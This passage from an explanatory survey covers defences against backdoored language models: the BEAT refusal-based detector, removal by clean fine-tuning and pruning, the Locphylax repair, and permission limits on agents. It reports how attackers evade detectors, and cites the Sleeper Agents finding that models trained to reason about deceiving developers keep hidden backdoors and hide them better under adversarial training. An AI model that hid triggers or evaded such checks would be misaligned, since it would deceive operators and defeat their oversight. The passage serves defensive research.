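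In a simplified case, all refusals are identical and differ from any other answer by 1. The score is then the change in the share of refusals. If the model refuses the probe alone ten times out of ten, nine times with a harmless question added and once with a triggered request added, the harmless question scores 0.1 and the triggered request scores 0.9. The defender sets a threshold between the two scores.

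Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoors they planted in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning, and on five Llama-2 models other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the human feedback used in safety training. The average AUC was 0.996. With a threshold set from 100 harmless inputs, BEAT caught 99% to 100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of harmless ones. It took about 0.9 seconds per input. Unlike ConfGuard on the common-sense questions, BEAT still worked when the attacker poisoned only a few examples. Its AUC was above 0.99 with just ten.

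Yi and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade BEAT. An attacker who knew the exact probe reduced the AUC to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The researchers call this attack unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it, which seems right as long as the defender does both. A second attack reduced the AUC to 0.47, but sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 brought it back to 0.96. A third made the backdoor harder to detect only by weakening it, and at an AUC of 0.80 the backdoor worked just 15% of the time.

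The test depends on the model normally refusing the probe. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that BEAT did no better than chance on four models. On two without safety training, the AUC was 0.04 and 0.10, so triggered inputs nearly always scored lower than clean ones. Those models already tended to comply with the probe, so the trigger had little refusal to remove.

BEAT would probably also miss a backdoor that changes what a model says about a company, because the model would still refuse the probe. It might catch a backdoor that replaces every answer with a fixed message, but Yi and colleagues tested it only on backdoors that switch off refusals.

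### Why fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor

A defender with access to the weights can try to remove the backdoor without waiting for it to activate. The simplest way is to train the model further on clean text, which may stop it from responding to the trigger.

In an early study, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion weights. A single trigger token made the models choose the attacker's label in one of four classification tasks. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text for 500 steps removed the backdoor, however long the attacker had trained it. That is about 0.1% of the roughly 400,000 steps needed to pretrain such a model.

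Kandpal and colleagues couldn't find a defence for users who control only the prompt. The prompts that gave the best accuracy also tended to make the backdoor work best. Putting the trigger in correctly labelled worked examples weakened the backdoor, but a defender would have to know the trigger to do this.

Later results were much less encouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models to avoid it. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the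 trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The BadEdit paper also reported that its backdoors survived fine-tuning.

*Backdoor Collapse* tested fine-tuning on clean examples against three backdoors, each with a different trigger, and the results varied widely. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.6% when the trigger was one short word, but left it at 100% when the trigger was a passage from Shakespeare. In Llama-3-8B, all three backdoors still worked at least 78% of the time.

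Part of the explanation may be how much the clean text has in common with the trigger. In the earlier description of the MLP matrix $W$, each input produces a key, and the trigger's key is $k$. A plain training step on an ordinary input with key $x$ changes the output for the trigger by

$$\Delta(Wk) = -\eta\,\delta\,(x \cdot k)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is a vector that shows how the layer's output contributed to the error. If the two keys don't overlap, $x \cdot k$ is zero and the step leaves the trigger's output as it was. SteerEdit and ROME-style edits deliberately use directions that ordinary text rarely uses, and a Lazarus neuron hardly fires on ordinary text. The precautions that hide these edits from ordinary tests should therefore also protect them from ordinary training. The protection isn't complete, because training also changes earlier layers, and therefore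 the keys, and because common training methods enlarge very small steps.

The method of attack probably matters too. Kandpal and colleagues' attack used a penalty to keep the weights close to the original model's, which preserved the model's other abilities but may also have left the backdoor easy to undo. Their clean text was also varied, so it probably exercised more of the model than examples from one task would.

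Fine-tuning also works better when the training examples directly oppose the target behaviour, as they did in Souly and colleagues' test of the German backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the target can't choose such examples deliberately. Training the weights won't remove a hidden instruction from a chat template.

### Pruning little-used neurons

A defender can remove the parts of a model that a backdoor is likely to use, instead of training the whole model. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs, then briefly fine-tuned the network to repair any damage. In tests on backdoored classifiers for faces, road signs and speech, this sometimes reduced the attack success rate to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4%. The defender has to run the network on clean data to find the inactive neurons, but the rest of the procedure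 takes little computing.

This method looks promising against Lazarus edits, because they use neurons that the model can spare. A defender could in principle switch off the spare neurons without knowing which ones the attacker had edited. But a large model may have many spare neurons across dozens of layers, and switching off all of them could do more harm than switching off a few.

Pruning also requires the backdoor to have its own neurons. BadEdit spreads its change across whole matrices, and some trained backdoors use attention heads that also produce normal output, so removing those parts would make the model worse at its normal tasks.

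### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Locphylax, the defence in *Backdoor Collapse*, starts by adding two more backdoors to the suspect model. The defender chooses two triggers and trains the model to give a fixed, harmless reply to both, with a penalty that pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers together. In the researchers' tests, the activations for inputs with the attacker's unknown trigger moved into the same region, and those inputs began to produce the same reply. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear, which also largely removes the unknown backdoor.

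For a negative film review, the model's answers change like this:

| Stage | No trigger | Attacker's trigger | Defender's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | Negative | Aha, negative | Negative |
| After adding the known backdoors | Negative | What can I say | What can I say |
| After the repair | Negative | Negative | Negative |

Some evidence suggests that the old and new backdoors come to rely on the same parts of the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker's backdoor at first depended most on attention heads in layer 18. After the defender added the new backdoors, which depended on layer 4, the attacker's backdoor came to depend on that layer too, and disabling one head there cut its success by 94% on average.

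The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 4.41% after the repair. This is the mean for three models, each with three fine-tuned backdoors:

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Mixing with clean weights | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on inputs without the trigger rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in all three models, and scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. Locphylax also cut the success rates of BadEdit and of backdoors planted through human feedback to between 0% and 8.25%. The BadEdit result is encouraging because BadEdit had reportedly survived ordinary fine-tuning.

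But the 4.41% comes from an easy test. The backdoors only made the model say "Aha" before its verdict on a film review, and the defender had clean examples of the same task. A real defender wouldn't know which task the attacker had chosen. A backdoor that used a sentence structure to trigger compliance with harmful requests still worked 23% of the time after the repair. Locphylax cut the success rate to zero for backdoors that make the model refuse at first and then comply, but that test used only 26 samples, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

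Locphylax needs access to the weights and two rounds of fine-tuning, and the paper gives no running time. A cautious defender would also check that the repaired model answers triggered inputs well, because the reproduction of the attention-head study found that the success rate alone can't show this.

### Biased answers are harder to repair cheaply

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that bias a model's output for or against a chosen topic. The attacker in the study builds the model, and so can poison as much of the training data as they like. Most earlier tests of defences used attackers who could poison only a few percent. The triggers were either particular words or the topic itself. Across more than 1,000 evaluations, both kinds could produce the intended bias, though negative opinions were easier to plant than positive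 ones.

Neither of the two defences tested requires knowledge of the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that a trigger makes these changes less smooth. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen uses the trusted model's token instead.

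Das and colleagues found that both approaches could mitigate the backdoors, but only by substantially reducing the model's general ability or using a lot of computation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CleanGen made answers take 2.4 times as long and used about 7 GB more memory. It also needs a trusted model with the same vocabulary. A defender who has one might prefer to use it instead of the suspect model, unless the suspect model is much more capable.

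Some newer attacks, including the one in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), are designed to withstand defences like those described so far.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A detector or a repair has to suit the kind of backdoor, but a limit on an agent's permissions blocks a forbidden action whatever caused it. If the software that runs an agent blocks connections to unknown servers, it does so whether the command came from edited neurons, poisoned training data or a hidden instruction in a template. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or even suspect a backdoor.

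A limit on a model's network access works only if it is enforced outside the model. A backdoored model may ignore an instruction in its prompt not to contact unknown servers, but a firewall can block the connection even if it does.

The most general rule is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that repairs a website needs to change the site's code, but it doesn't need the company's payroll files or an administrator's password. If a backdoor activates, the attacker gets only the access the agent had. Passwords that expire when the task ends also limit how long an attacker could use them.

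A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the machine. The operator can give the agent a disposable copy of the files and review its changes before applying them to the real system. If the file-deleting backdoor in *Kerkoporta* activated in the sandbox, the operator would lose the agent's work on that task but not the original files.

Restricting an agent's network access is especially useful against short commands that fetch a longer program, such as the one in the Lazarus demonstration, because the fetch fails if the agent can reach only approved addresses. The same restriction would have stopped the shopping agent in Fogel and colleagues' demonstration from sending card details to an outside server. It offers less protection if an approved address accepts uploads from anyone, as many file-sharing and code-hosting sites do.

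The operator can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments, deleting shared data, publishing software and changing who has access to a system. The approval screen should show the exact command or payment, because a backdoored model could describe it misleadingly. People who approve dozens of routine steps a day tend to stop reading them, so the operator should keep approval requests rare.

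Here is how these limits would apply to some of the attacks described earlier:

| What the backdoor makes the model do | Limit that helps | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run a script | Approved network addresses only | Harmful commands that need no download |
| Delete working files | Disposable copy in a sandbox | Loss of the current task's work |
| Send card details elsewhere | Approved addresses, payment details kept outside the agent | A bad purchase from an approved shop |
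| Write code with a security flaw | Testing and review before release | A flaw that reviewers miss |
| Recommend a company unfairly | None of these limits | The user follows the advice |

In the last two rows, the harmful output is the ordinary product of the agent's work, so the agent needs no unusual permission to deliver it. Faulty code does no damage inside the sandbox, but it can once somebody copies it into a working system. These limits also don't stop the batch attack that sends one user's answer to another, because the leak happens inside the model's server and the attacker receives the data as a normal reply.

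A backdoored model can do harm through biased advice alone, without acting as an agent. If it recommends one supplier over a better one, no software carries out a suspicious action, and a person who approves the purchase may be relying on the same advice. The operator can compare important recommendations with those of an unrelated model or a human expert, but this takes extra time and money, and two models trained on similar data may share the same bias.
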